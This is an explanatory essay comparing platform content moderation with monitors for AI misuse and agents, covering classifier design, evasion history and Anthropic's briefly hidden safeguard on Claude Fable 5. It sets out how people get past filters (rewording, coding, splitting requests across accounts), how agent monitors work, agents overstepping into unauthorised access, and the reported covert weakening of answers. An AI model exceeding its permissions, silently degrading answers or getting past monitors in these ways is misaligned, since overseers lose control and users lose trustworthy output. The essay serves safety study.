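# What Content Moderation on Online Platforms Teaches about AI Monitors Facing Adversaries Who Adapt

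## How platforms moderate content and how AI monitors work

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and acting on violations. It is part of trust and safety, a wider field whose teams find and limit abuse on online services. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos (a former head of security at Facebook), Grossman and Pfefferkorn, traces these teams to the late 1990s and distinguishes their job from computer security. Hackers make a system do something its builders never intended, whereas harassers and propagandists cause harm by using the product as it was designed to be used.

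Companies that build AI models now have a similar problem. A person can ask a chatbot in ordinary language for help with a fraud, and the request can succeed without breaking any part of the software. In response, the companies use monitors, which are automated systems that read activity and flag or block what looks harmful. Platforms and AI developers both build on classifiers, models that score how likely a piece of content is to belong to a category such as hate speech. Both also face adaptive adversaries, opponents who change their behaviour in response to what the monitor catches.

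### One post through a platform

When someone posts a photo with a caption to Facebook, software checks it first. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, far more than the company's thousands of reviewers could read.

It begins by comparing the photo with material that somebody has already judged. The platform converts the image to a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and looks for a match among the hashes of known violations. Platforms keep their own databases of these hashes, and outside organizations maintain shared ones. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a chapter from the field's professional association, names the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism as two such organizations. The technique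 is fairly old. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* dates YouTube's matching system for copyrighted material to 2007 and PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and computer scientist Hany Farid built to find images of child sexual abuse, to 2009.

Near matches are harder to handle than exact ones. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates this with three images. The first is a misleading post about public health. The second is a screenshot of that post, with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline true. The platform wants to remove the screenshot and keep the corrected version, but a matcher loose enough to catch the screenshot may well remove the corrected version too.

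A photo that nobody has judged before has no entry in any database, so the platform uses classifiers instead. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, interviewed platforms and moderation vendors for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Most ran each item through many systems that tagged it, then applied separate rules to decide whether to block it or send it for review. Meta describes the same split, in which one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a second system deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a person.

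The rules are based on thresholds. In TSPA's example, a classifier scores posts from 0 to 1, and the platform automatically removes anything above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. Posts that score lower stay up, at least until a user reports them. With a higher threshold, the platform acts on fewer harmless posts but misses more harmful ones. A platform may also base its thresholds on how many cases its reviewers can handle.

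Suppose the photo scores 0.9 and enters Meta's review queue. Meta ranks the queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, rather than by order of arrival. Reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them trivial or plainly harmless. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the ranking now includes both user reports and posts found by software, so a post that software found can be reviewed before one that a user reported.

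If the reviewer removes the photo, the person who posted it can appeal. TSPA considers appeals essential because nearly every automated system has some known rate of error. It notes that platforms automate appeals less than other steps because the purpose of appeals is to check the automation. Meta is gradually letting AI systems make more of the first decisions, but people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026.

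Meta then uses every reviewer decision as training data. Winder and colleagues found that platforms also pay people to label samples of live content, along with items on which the classifier was unsure. The samples matter because a platform that trained its classifier only on posts it had already flagged would get no examples of what the classifier misses. TSPA also warns that a classifier biased against some kind of post sends more of those posts to review, and the extra labels can make the bias stronger.

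### One conversation through a misuse monitor

A misuse monitor looks for people using an AI model to do harm. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one for the company's Claude models, and much of it would be familiar to a platform moderator. When a user uploads an image, Anthropic compares its hash with databases of known child sexual abuse material. During the conversation, several versions of Claude act as classifiers, each checking for one type of violation. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt that redirect the reply. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether.

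Much of the detection here also relies on matching. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, about five-sixths, and a classifier for material not in any database produced 2,018. These counts don't measure how much new material both methods missed.

AI monitors have less time to act than platform moderators. A platform can take a post down an hour late and still spare everyone who would have seen it afterwards, but an AI developer that wants to keep dangerous instructions from a user has to act before the user reads them, on every exchange, at a cost it can afford. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's two-stage filter against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, for chemical, biological, radiological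 and nuclear weapons. The first stage screens all traffic with a probe, a classifier that takes very little compute because it works on the numbers the model already computes while producing a reply. Whatever the probe flags goes to a stronger classifier, which judges the answer together with the question because, according to the technical paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the previous generation was vulnerable from examining outputs in isolation.

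Escalation means passing a flagged case to a judge that takes more resources to use. On platforms that judge has usually been a person, but in Anthropic's system it is another model. Because a flag from the probe only triggers a second check, Anthropic could let the probe raise many false alarms. Over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

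Some misuse is only visible across many exchanges. One request to draft a political comment is unremarkable, but thousands from the same account may be a propaganda campaign. For certain risks, Anthropic summarises interactions after the fact and analyses the summaries for patterns across an account, which can lead to a warning or a ban. The company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. The total number of bans does not measure how many people sought dangerous help, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists opening an account from an unsupported country as grounds for a ban.

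Users can contest only the decisions they know about. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to complaints by promising to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns, Fortune reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### One task through an agent monitor

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. An agent monitor looks for harmful actions by an agent, whoever caused them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at first asked users to approve commands one by one. Users accepted 93% of the requests, and many had stopped paying close attention. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a monitor that could approve commands in the user's place, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works.

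In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a software project. Under auto mode, the agent can read files without any check because reading changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review the edits later. A command to delete branches from the remote copy of the project goes to a classifier. The classifier first answers only yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the command, it judges the same material again, reasoning step by step. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to persuade it to approve a command.

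The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the monitor blocks the deletion. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for many customers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed approval requests, one of which the experimenters had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, and people with more at stake might do better.

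Developers also monitor agents inside their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They escalate suspicious activity to automated investigators, which review the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Once someone decides to stop a job, OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, compared with 1% for Anthropic's filtering of conversations, though OpenAI's investigators have much more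 to read.

### The person and the agent

An AI monitor may face two different adversaries. One is a person misusing the model, who wants malware, for example, and who learns what the filter stops, rewords the request and perhaps opens another account. The other is the agent itself, when it takes a harmful action that its user did not want. In the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) sorts AI harms by who causes them and places trust and safety in the category where a human uses AI as a tool. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as separate dangers in released models.

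An agent can do damage without opposing anyone. Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may mistake a shared resource for a disposable one. It may be hijacked through prompt injection, in which a human attacker plants instructions in a file or web page. Or the model may be misaligned, though Anthropic wrote when describing auto mode that it did not currently see this in practice. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, but any of the four causes can lead to such access.

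The comparison with platforms fits human adversaries better than AI agents. A banned spammer loses time and money, but an agent has no account of its own to lose. Developers can also inspect an agent's internal activity and often its written reasoning, which no platform could do with a spammer. People disagree about how far the comparison applies to agents.

### Measuring a monitor

Every monitor misses some harmful activity and flags some harmless activity. In an invented example, a service handles 12,500 messages in a day, runs its monitor on 10,000 of them, and later learns which of those 10,000 were harmful.

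| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 248 | 9,752 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags: 150 of 200, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 98 of 9,800, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 150 of 248, or about 60%.
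- Prevalence is the share of all activity that is harmful: 200 of 10,000, or 2%, among the messages the monitor checked. Platforms may count views instead of posts, which gives more weight to a harmful post that many people see.
- Coverage is the share of activity on which the monitor runs at all: 10,000 of 12,500, or 80%.

The same monitor can have a false-positive rate of 1% and a precision of 60%, because precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier, and it falls as the harm gets rarer. Definitions of prevalence vary. Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, defines it as the bad content that got past the system, divided by the total, which here would be 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.

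Auto mode's published results show a trade-off between false positives and missed dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, which is a recall of 83%. That is about nine misses in 52 cases, so a few more or fewer would change the rate noticeably. On 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out, the same pipeline had a recall of 94%. Recall is always measured on a particular set of harmful cases, which can't include attacks that nobody has thought of.

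Coverage gets less attention. OpenAI monitors all training and evaluation with tools for models above a certain capability, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing this work accounts for.

### The longer record

AI monitors have a few years of history at most, and much of it is internal to the companies that run them. Platforms have run classifiers against determined opponents for well over a decade, in public view and with money at stake on both sides. Stamos credits trust and safety with decades of practical experience of problems that AI safety "is just discovering". Email spam filtering was the forerunner. A spammer can send in bulk for almost nothing, profits from whatever arrives, and can test a message on their own mailbox first. When the filter's operators retrain it on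 new spam, the spammer rewrites the message. Some spammers also attacked the training itself. TSPA explains that if a filter has learned to associate a certain word with spam, an adversary can post a lot of useful, innocent material containing that word until the association weakens and the original advertisement gets through. One Arabic-language campaign on Twitter succeeded with a variant of this, mixing spam for Viagra, weight-loss products and hair treatments into a high volume of good-quality posts.

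## How people learn to get past a content filter

The Arabic-language spammers on Twitter mixed advertisements with innocent material, which is one of the oldest ways to get past a filter. Spammers mostly find such tricks by trial and error. They send something, see what happens, change it and send it again, and whatever works soon spreads to other people. How fast they can do this depends largely on how much effort or money each change takes and how much they can learn from the platform's response.

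### The costs on each side

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a defender and an evader. The defender builds a classifier that labels each message as harmful or innocent. The evader can alter harmful messages before they reach the classifier but can't alter innocent ones, because other people write those.

In this game, the defender loses a little for every harmful message that gets through and much more for every innocent message blocked, and may also lose something for each feature of a message it measures. The evader loses something for each alteration and gains a fixed amount for each harmful message that gets through. A spammer will therefore disguise a message only if the smallest loss from a disguise that works is less than the gain from delivery. Some disguises aren't worth using even though they require no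 money, because an email altered beyond recognition no longer sells the product.

The filter in their example was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It scores each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and blocks any message whose total exceeds a threshold. Call the excess the *gap*. If change *i* costs the evader *wᵢ* and lowers the total by *gᵢ*, the evader wants the set of changes that

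minimises Σ *wᵢ*, subject to Σ *gᵢ* ≥ *gap*.

Suppose a message scores 6 points over the threshold. Adding one innocent word would lower its score by 4, another by 3 and a third by 1, but each added word makes the message worth 1 less to the spammer. The spammer will add the first two words, which bring the score below the threshold, only if delivering the original message would be worth more than 2.

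Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, or replace up to 20 with synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate email was ten times as bad for the defender as missing a spam.

| Spammer's move | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by a filter built to expect the move |
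|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Swapping in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words cut the ordinary filter's recall from about 80% to zero. The filter blocked two legitimate messages both before and after the attack, so an operator who looked only at complaints about lost mail would not have noticed the attack.

The second filter recovered nearly all the loss by allowing for disguise. To judge how likely a message *x′* was to be spam, it added up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into *x′*:

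P(*x′* observed, given spam) = Σ P(*x*, given spam), over every original *x* whose best disguise is *x′*.

The sum also includes *x′* itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. The defender must know which changes the spammer can make and what they cost to calculate this. The method was less successful against synonyms, and about a third of the spam still got through.

The spammer and the defender played the word-adding game over many rounds and never reached a stable outcome. Once the filter retrained on the words the spammer had added, those words became signs of spam, so the spammer switched to others. The first words then began to look legitimate again, which made them useful as a disguise, and the defender's results alternated between two values.

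The simulated spammer also knew the filter's exact scores, which real spammers don't. A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and asked how an evader could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes, and demonstrated them on real spam data. So a company can keep its filter's code and training data secret and still reveal enough through the filter's decisions for someone to evade it.

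### Four phases of an attack

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described in 2011 how the cycle looked from inside a platform that was checking 25 billion user actions a day. They divided it into four phases:

1. Attack: nobody has noticed yet, and the attacker is largely free to continue.
2. Detect: Facebook has noticed but is still preparing a response, for example by training a model.
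3. Defense: the response works, and the attacker has not yet realised.
4. Mutate: the attacker has realised and is looking for a way around it.

The attacker controls the first two phases, and the defender controls the last two. Facebook tried to shorten the attacker's phases and lengthen its own until the attack was no longer worthwhile.

Early phishers on Facebook, who tried to trick people out of their passwords, took over accounts and used them to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of friends. Facebook filtered these easily. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images, and spread their messages across different parts of the site. Facebook responded by using spam reports from users, the internet addresses that messages came from, and the odd formatting, which now helped Facebook detect the messages, much as the added words did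 in Dalvi's game. Because Facebook was checking internet addresses, phishers had to send their messages through botnets, networks of hijacked computers, which are much harder to obtain than a new subject line.

Facebook valued speed more than accuracy. Stein and colleagues preferred to respond to an attack today, when it affected 1,000 users, with a 2% false-positive rate than to respond tomorrow, when it affected 100,000, with a 1% rate. One phishing campaign grew as victims gave up their passwords and the attackers used their accounts to spread it, and Facebook detected it only in the eighth hour. A fast response limits the damage when harm spreads this way, but it helps much less when a single success does most of the harm, as it would if someone obtained usable instructions for a weapon.

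Facebook also lengthened the third phase by concealing its response. It hid a suspected phisher's messages from the intended victims but left them visible to the phisher. It also tried to deceive attackers who set up test accounts to check whether their messages were arriving.

### Misspelled tags on Instagram

Instagram openly restricted hashtags used by communities that promote eating disorders, blocking searches for several and putting warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had moved to altered spellings of the restricted tags, including the one that gave the paper its title.

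A second analysis of more than two million posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), found that altered spellings in the community grew more frequent over time. The three tags in the title show how much a word's spelling can change while remaining readable.

Instagram's restrictions were easy to study from outside, since anyone could search for a tag and see whether it still worked. Users also spread a new spelling just by posting with it, because hashtags help people find one another's posts. Evasion may not explain all the variation, however. As Stewart and colleagues point out, communities also use distinctive language to build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders, and some users probably kept the odd spellings for that reason.

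By 2026 these communities relied on much more than spelling. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos in which certain animal images stand for frailty, and an ordinary word in the caption signals to insiders what to post in the comments. A text filter cannot interpret the images, and banning the caption word would remove many innocent videos. The paper calls the problem self-compounding, because people coin each new term to get around the ban on the last one.

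### Altered copies of the Christchurch video

A video can be hard to stop even after moderators have judged it, though it should be easier to stop than a vocabulary that keeps changing. Facebook learned this in March 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live.

*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) reports that the live broadcast of the attack had fewer than 200 views while it was running and about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it. No user reported it during the broadcast, and Facebook's classifiers didn't flag it, partly because the company had few examples of such footage to train on. Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, worried that a system sensitive enough to catch it might also flag thousands of streams of violent video games and make the real emergencies harder to find.

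Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy. Facebook hashed the original so its systems could recognise other uploads. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after people posted them.

Those figures imply that about 80% of the copies Facebook found were stopped at upload. The recall is unknown because nobody knows how many copies Facebook missed. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* documented copies still on the site a year later, by which time Facebook reported having removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack.

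The matching failed on so many copies because they no longer looked alike. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some came from a core group who worked together to re-edit the video to evade the matcher. Many others came from people who filmed a television with a phone or recorded their own screens, without trying to evade anything. Websites seeking visitors cut the footage into new formats. Rosen explained that official Islamic State propaganda had been easier to match because television stations did not rebroadcast it and ordinary users did not widely share it.

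Facebook responded by comparing soundtracks, which often stayed the same when the picture had changed. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) explains that the company also added more than 800 versions of the video to the database it shares with other platforms.

Matching works only while people keep circulating the same material, as they long did with child abuse images. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, cite an estimate that several hundred thousand such images circulated repeatedly. In 2023 a single meme led to more than a million reports to NCMEC in one day, and the centre coped only because software could group the copies. It could not have grouped a million different AI-generated images that way. Kelley and colleagues held workshops with 43 trust and safety experts, who broadly expected attackers to have the advantage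 at first and defenders to catch up later with their own AI tools. This was a forecast, and the workshops didn't measure whether it was happening.

### Coded words on TikTok

TikTok users have developed a coded vocabulary, known as algospeak, to avoid automated moderation. They write "seggs" for sex, for example, or "unalive" for kill. Many of them aren't trying to break any rule. In interviews in June and July 2022, nineteen creators in the United States, Britain and Canada explained why they used algospeak. They made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life, race and pole dancing, and thought TikTok was restricting material its published guidelines allowed.

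These creators worked out their ideas about the filter by experiment. One reposted a video on LGBTQ+ issues until it appeared in people's recommendations on the eleventh attempt. Another lost the soundtrack of a video after naming a sex toy and concluded that TikTok kept a list of forbidden words. Others compared their removed videos with ones that stayed up, or copied what other creators did.

Several creators also noticed that the codes stopped working over time. Replacing letters with numbers or symbols failed once TikTok's systems seemed to recognise the pattern, and one creator who had often used "seggs" came to expect that TikTok would learn what it meant. Entirely new words worked for longer. Some people switched to emojis and hand gestures, or whispered the risky words. One creator put the success rate of coded language at 90%, though she had no way to measure it.

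The interviews show that people with no technical training can learn from removals and view counts alone. Whether the creators' theories about TikTok's filter were right matters less than it might seem, because a creator could keep whatever appeared to work. But the creators were guessing at hidden rules, and the interviewers had recruited them because they already used coded words, so the interviews can't establish how the filter worked or how often the codes beat it.

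Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, found that the codes helped creators avoid penalties but often got in the way of making good videos. In Dalvi's terms, a creator gave up some quality with each change.

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in at least 11.05% (about 194) of 1,755 potentially harmful videos from the recommendation feeds of teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video services. The researchers identified 13 types of coded term. The true share could be higher, because they counted only terms that they recognised in titles, captions, on-screen text and speech.

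A heavily coded message may get past the filter but make no sense to its audience. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They altered each of 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways, at five levels of intensity, to make 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether items were misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to recover the altered words.

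The results depended heavily on the type of code. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, it took an average of 2.7 code words or 4.4 paraphrased words for half the sentences to escape detection. Altered spellings that didn't form another word did very little, and the model still flagged more than 80% of those sentences at the highest level. Code words also destroyed the meaning fastest. The model recovered the original word in only 40% of cases after a single substitution, so by this measure the meaning was lost before the sentences escaped detection.

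Fillies and colleagues did not test human readers, who might have done better. A community that already shares a code can read far more of it than a model seeing a word for the first time. Recovering exact words is also a poor test of understanding, especially for paraphrases, which can keep the meaning while changing every word. The experiment supports the general claim that more coding makes both detection and interpretation harder, but it doesn't show how much coding would evade detection and still be understood by a real audience.

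### What changes when the reader is an AI model

People who misuse AI models have similar tactics. They reword a request, put it in code or another language, or hide it in harmless material. Some invent a legitimate purpose. Others split a task into parts that each look innocent, and may spread those parts over several accounts.

Rewording a request to a chatbot resembles swapping synonyms in an email to get past a spam filter, and burying the request in harmless text resembles adding innocent words. Splitting a request into parts has no good equivalent in the Instagram or TikTok cases, because a post has to make sense to the people who see it, while someone using a chatbot can collect the parts and assemble them alone. This is one reason Anthropic looks for patterns across an account as well as judging individual exchanges. A person who knows about such checks may open more accounts, so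 how much the checks deter them depends on how difficult or expensive it is to open one.

The trade-off between concealment and meaning is also different for AI models. A coded post on TikTok has to get past a machine but stay clear to people, whereas a coded request to an AI model has to get past one machine but stay clear to another. If the monitor is much weaker than the model it protects, the model will understand some requests that the monitor cannot. Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's own internal calculations, may narrow this gap, since whatever the model has understood should leave some trace there. Even if a coded request gets past the filter, the coding may make the model's answer worse.

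People trying to get past a filter get faster feedback from a chatbot than from most platforms. A spammer has to check whether an email arrived, and a TikTok creator may wait hours for view counts, which could be low for reasons other than moderation. A chatbot usually answers or refuses within seconds. Once somebody finds a jailbreak, people who couldn't have found it themselves can copy it, just as Instagram users could copy a spelling that got past the filter.

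These differences make it tempting for developers to reveal less.

### What enforcement reveals

A platform that notifies users as soon as it removes a post tells them that the post wasn't allowed. If it also gives a reason, they learn which part to change. Honest users need this information to correct a mistake or appeal a bad decision, but evaders can use it to plan their next attempt.

Delaying a penalty makes it harder for people to learn what triggered it. Makers of online games often identify players who use cheating software, wait for days or weeks, and then ban them all together in a "ban wave". By then a cheater has done many things that could have triggered the ban, and the people who sell the software can't easily tell which feature was detected. Meanwhile, everyone else has had to keep playing against cheaters. An AI developer could delay banning an account in the same way, but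 it has to refuse a dangerous request at once, and the user learns something from the refusal.

Silent restriction gives the user no notice, as in Facebook's treatment of suspected phishers. On social media it is usually called shadowbanning. The user's posts stay up, but few or no other people see them. An attacker may then waste effort for longer on messages that nobody receives.

People can learn to get past a filter even when the platform doesn't tell them it has restricted their posts. TikTok creators suspected a shadowban when a video had no views, so they changed their wording. A professional spammer can check more systematically by comparing posts across many accounts. Ordinary users may never discover that they have been restricted. Keeping restrictions secret can therefore harm users who were restricted by mistake more than the people the policy was meant to stop.

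The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, rejects the argument that platforms must keep the rules of their recommendation systems secret to stop spammers. Many creators depend on these systems for their income. EFF points out that in computer security, relying on an attacker's ignorance is considered futile, and a good system should work even when the adversary understands it.

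That principle fits encryption better than it fits classifiers. Someone who knows exactly how a good encryption method works still can't read a message without the key, but a content classifier has no key, so anyone who knows exactly where it draws the line can stay just on the permitted side. Banks and tax authorities also keep some of their fraud-detection methods confidential, so moderation is less of an exception than EFF suggests. EFF's objection is still useful as a test of a filter's quality. If a filter works only while nobody tests it, its operator should expect it to stop working, and Lowd and Meek showed how little inside knowledge an evader may need.

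European law allows some secrecy but limits it. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict that content for being illegal or against their terms. The duty covers removal, demotion and account suspension. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule it is based on, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it.

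The article exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly what most people call spam. The exception makes sense because bulk spammers make many attempts, so they would learn the most from explanations, and they have the weakest claim to them. It doesn't cover every organised adversary. The operators of a political propaganda campaign, for instance, aren't sending commercial content, so they would normally be entitled to reasons.

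Under Article 17, the duty to explain begins when the platform imposes the restriction, so a company can wait before banning an account but can't demote an ordinary user's posts without telling them why. The article was written for services that store what users post, and its application to a chatbot's private replies is much less clear. Still, the distinction between bulk deception and an individual user's request is useful for judging what an AI developer should disclose.

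### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried silent restriction when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, that safeguards would weaken the model's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would receive a reply with no sign that it had been weakened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

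Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology openly passed flagged requests to a less powerful model. Anthropic therefore chose secrecy for one kind of request when it already had a visible method in use for others.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding a safeguard. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. The company could aim a hidden one more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

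If users don't know when the filter has acted, they have little reason to reword their requests, and developers can limit the filter to the requests they most want to stop. Once users can see each decision, some will look for wording that the filter just misses. If developers widen the filter to catch those variations, it will also catch some innocent requests, so making decisions visible raises the false-positive rate even if the classifier itself is no worse.

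Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert restriction appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, described it as "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case of people who regard AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Other critics of the policy usually agreed with Anthropic on safety.

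The company reversed course the day after the release. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers using Claude through its API would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said. It also told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats, but it did not say how many more.

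Hiding the safeguard was harder to defend than hiding a response to phishing, because many of the people asking Claude about AI development were paying customers doing legitimate work, while Facebook's suspected phishers were sending messages that no recipient wanted. A customer who received a weakened answer might have relied on it, spent money testing it or wrongly concluded that an idea didn't work. Even researchers whom the filter never flagged had reason to doubt any poor answer once they knew that Claude's answers might be deliberately weakened, although the company expected to interfere with only three requests in ten thousand.

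The secrecy was also only partial, since Anthropic had told the public that the safeguard existed and hid only the times when it acted. A rival laboratory, presumably among the users Anthropic most wanted to restrict, could read the system card and compare Claude's answers with those of other models. An individual researcher would have had more trouble doing this. It is therefore uncertain how much protection Anthropic gave up by reversing its decision, and the episode was too short to test it.

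Making the safeguard visible answered only one of the objections, because the restriction on AI development remained. Willison welcomed the change but wrote that Anthropic would have done much better to drop that category of refusals.

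## Why classifiers get worse after launch

A classifier learns from examples collected before a certain date, then judges material that people produce later. Classifier decay is the fall in its accuracy as that material changes, and it can happen even when nobody is trying to evade the classifier.

### Four causes of decay

The most ordinary reason classifiers get worse is that people start discussing new topics. Contro l'odio, an Italian web service launched in 2018, maps hate speech against immigrants on Twitter with a classifier trained on tweets from 2017. In January 2019, the Sea Watch, a rescue ship that the Italian government refused to let into its ports, dominated tweets about immigration. A month earlier, many of those tweets had been about a United Nations migration pact. A classifier trained on tweets from 2017 had little chance to learn how people would express hatred about either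 topic.

Words also change meaning. An ordinary word can become an insult, or the people a slur was aimed at can reclaim it, so the correct label for the same sentence can change from one year to the next.

Deliberate evasion differs from both because it depends on the classifier. Evaders look for the kinds of content a filter handles badly, while news events are no more likely to involve those kinds than any others.

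Finally, the company may change its policy. The posts stay the same, but the classifier goes on enforcing the old rules.

These causes require different fixes. A classifier estimates P(harmful | content), the probability that an item breaks the rules given its content. A new topic changes which items arrive but not this probability, so the old labels remain correct and the developer mainly needs more examples. A new meaning or policy changes the probability, which makes some old labels wrong. The developer has to correct or discard those labels, because adding new examples alone would leave contradictory labels in the training data.

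### Testing on the future

The usual way of testing a classifier doesn't show how much worse it will get after launch. A developer collects labelled examples, shuffles them, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. Both parts then cover the same period, so the test includes nothing from after the training period.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect of shuffling old and new apps together when testing software that detects malicious Android apps. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. Malware comes in families of close relatives, and shuffling puts at least one member of almost every family into the training data. That includes families nobody had seen when the earlier apps appeared, which a classifier in actual use could not have been trained on.

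They retested two well-known classifiers and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Classifier | Shuffled test | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

In the shuffled test, the classifiers also trained on nine-tenths of the apps instead of a single year's, which may explain some of the gap. But the classifiers scored 0.76 and 0.49 when Pendlebury and colleagues tested them on apps older than their training data, so future malware was harder to recognise than past malware.

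An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide a classifier's decline, even when the training apps are older than the test apps. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 on later apps, but a program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

To compare classifiers over time, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a measure called area under time. If *f(xₖ)* is the score in month *k* and there are *N* months, then

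AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f(xₖ)* + *f(xₖ₊₁)*] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

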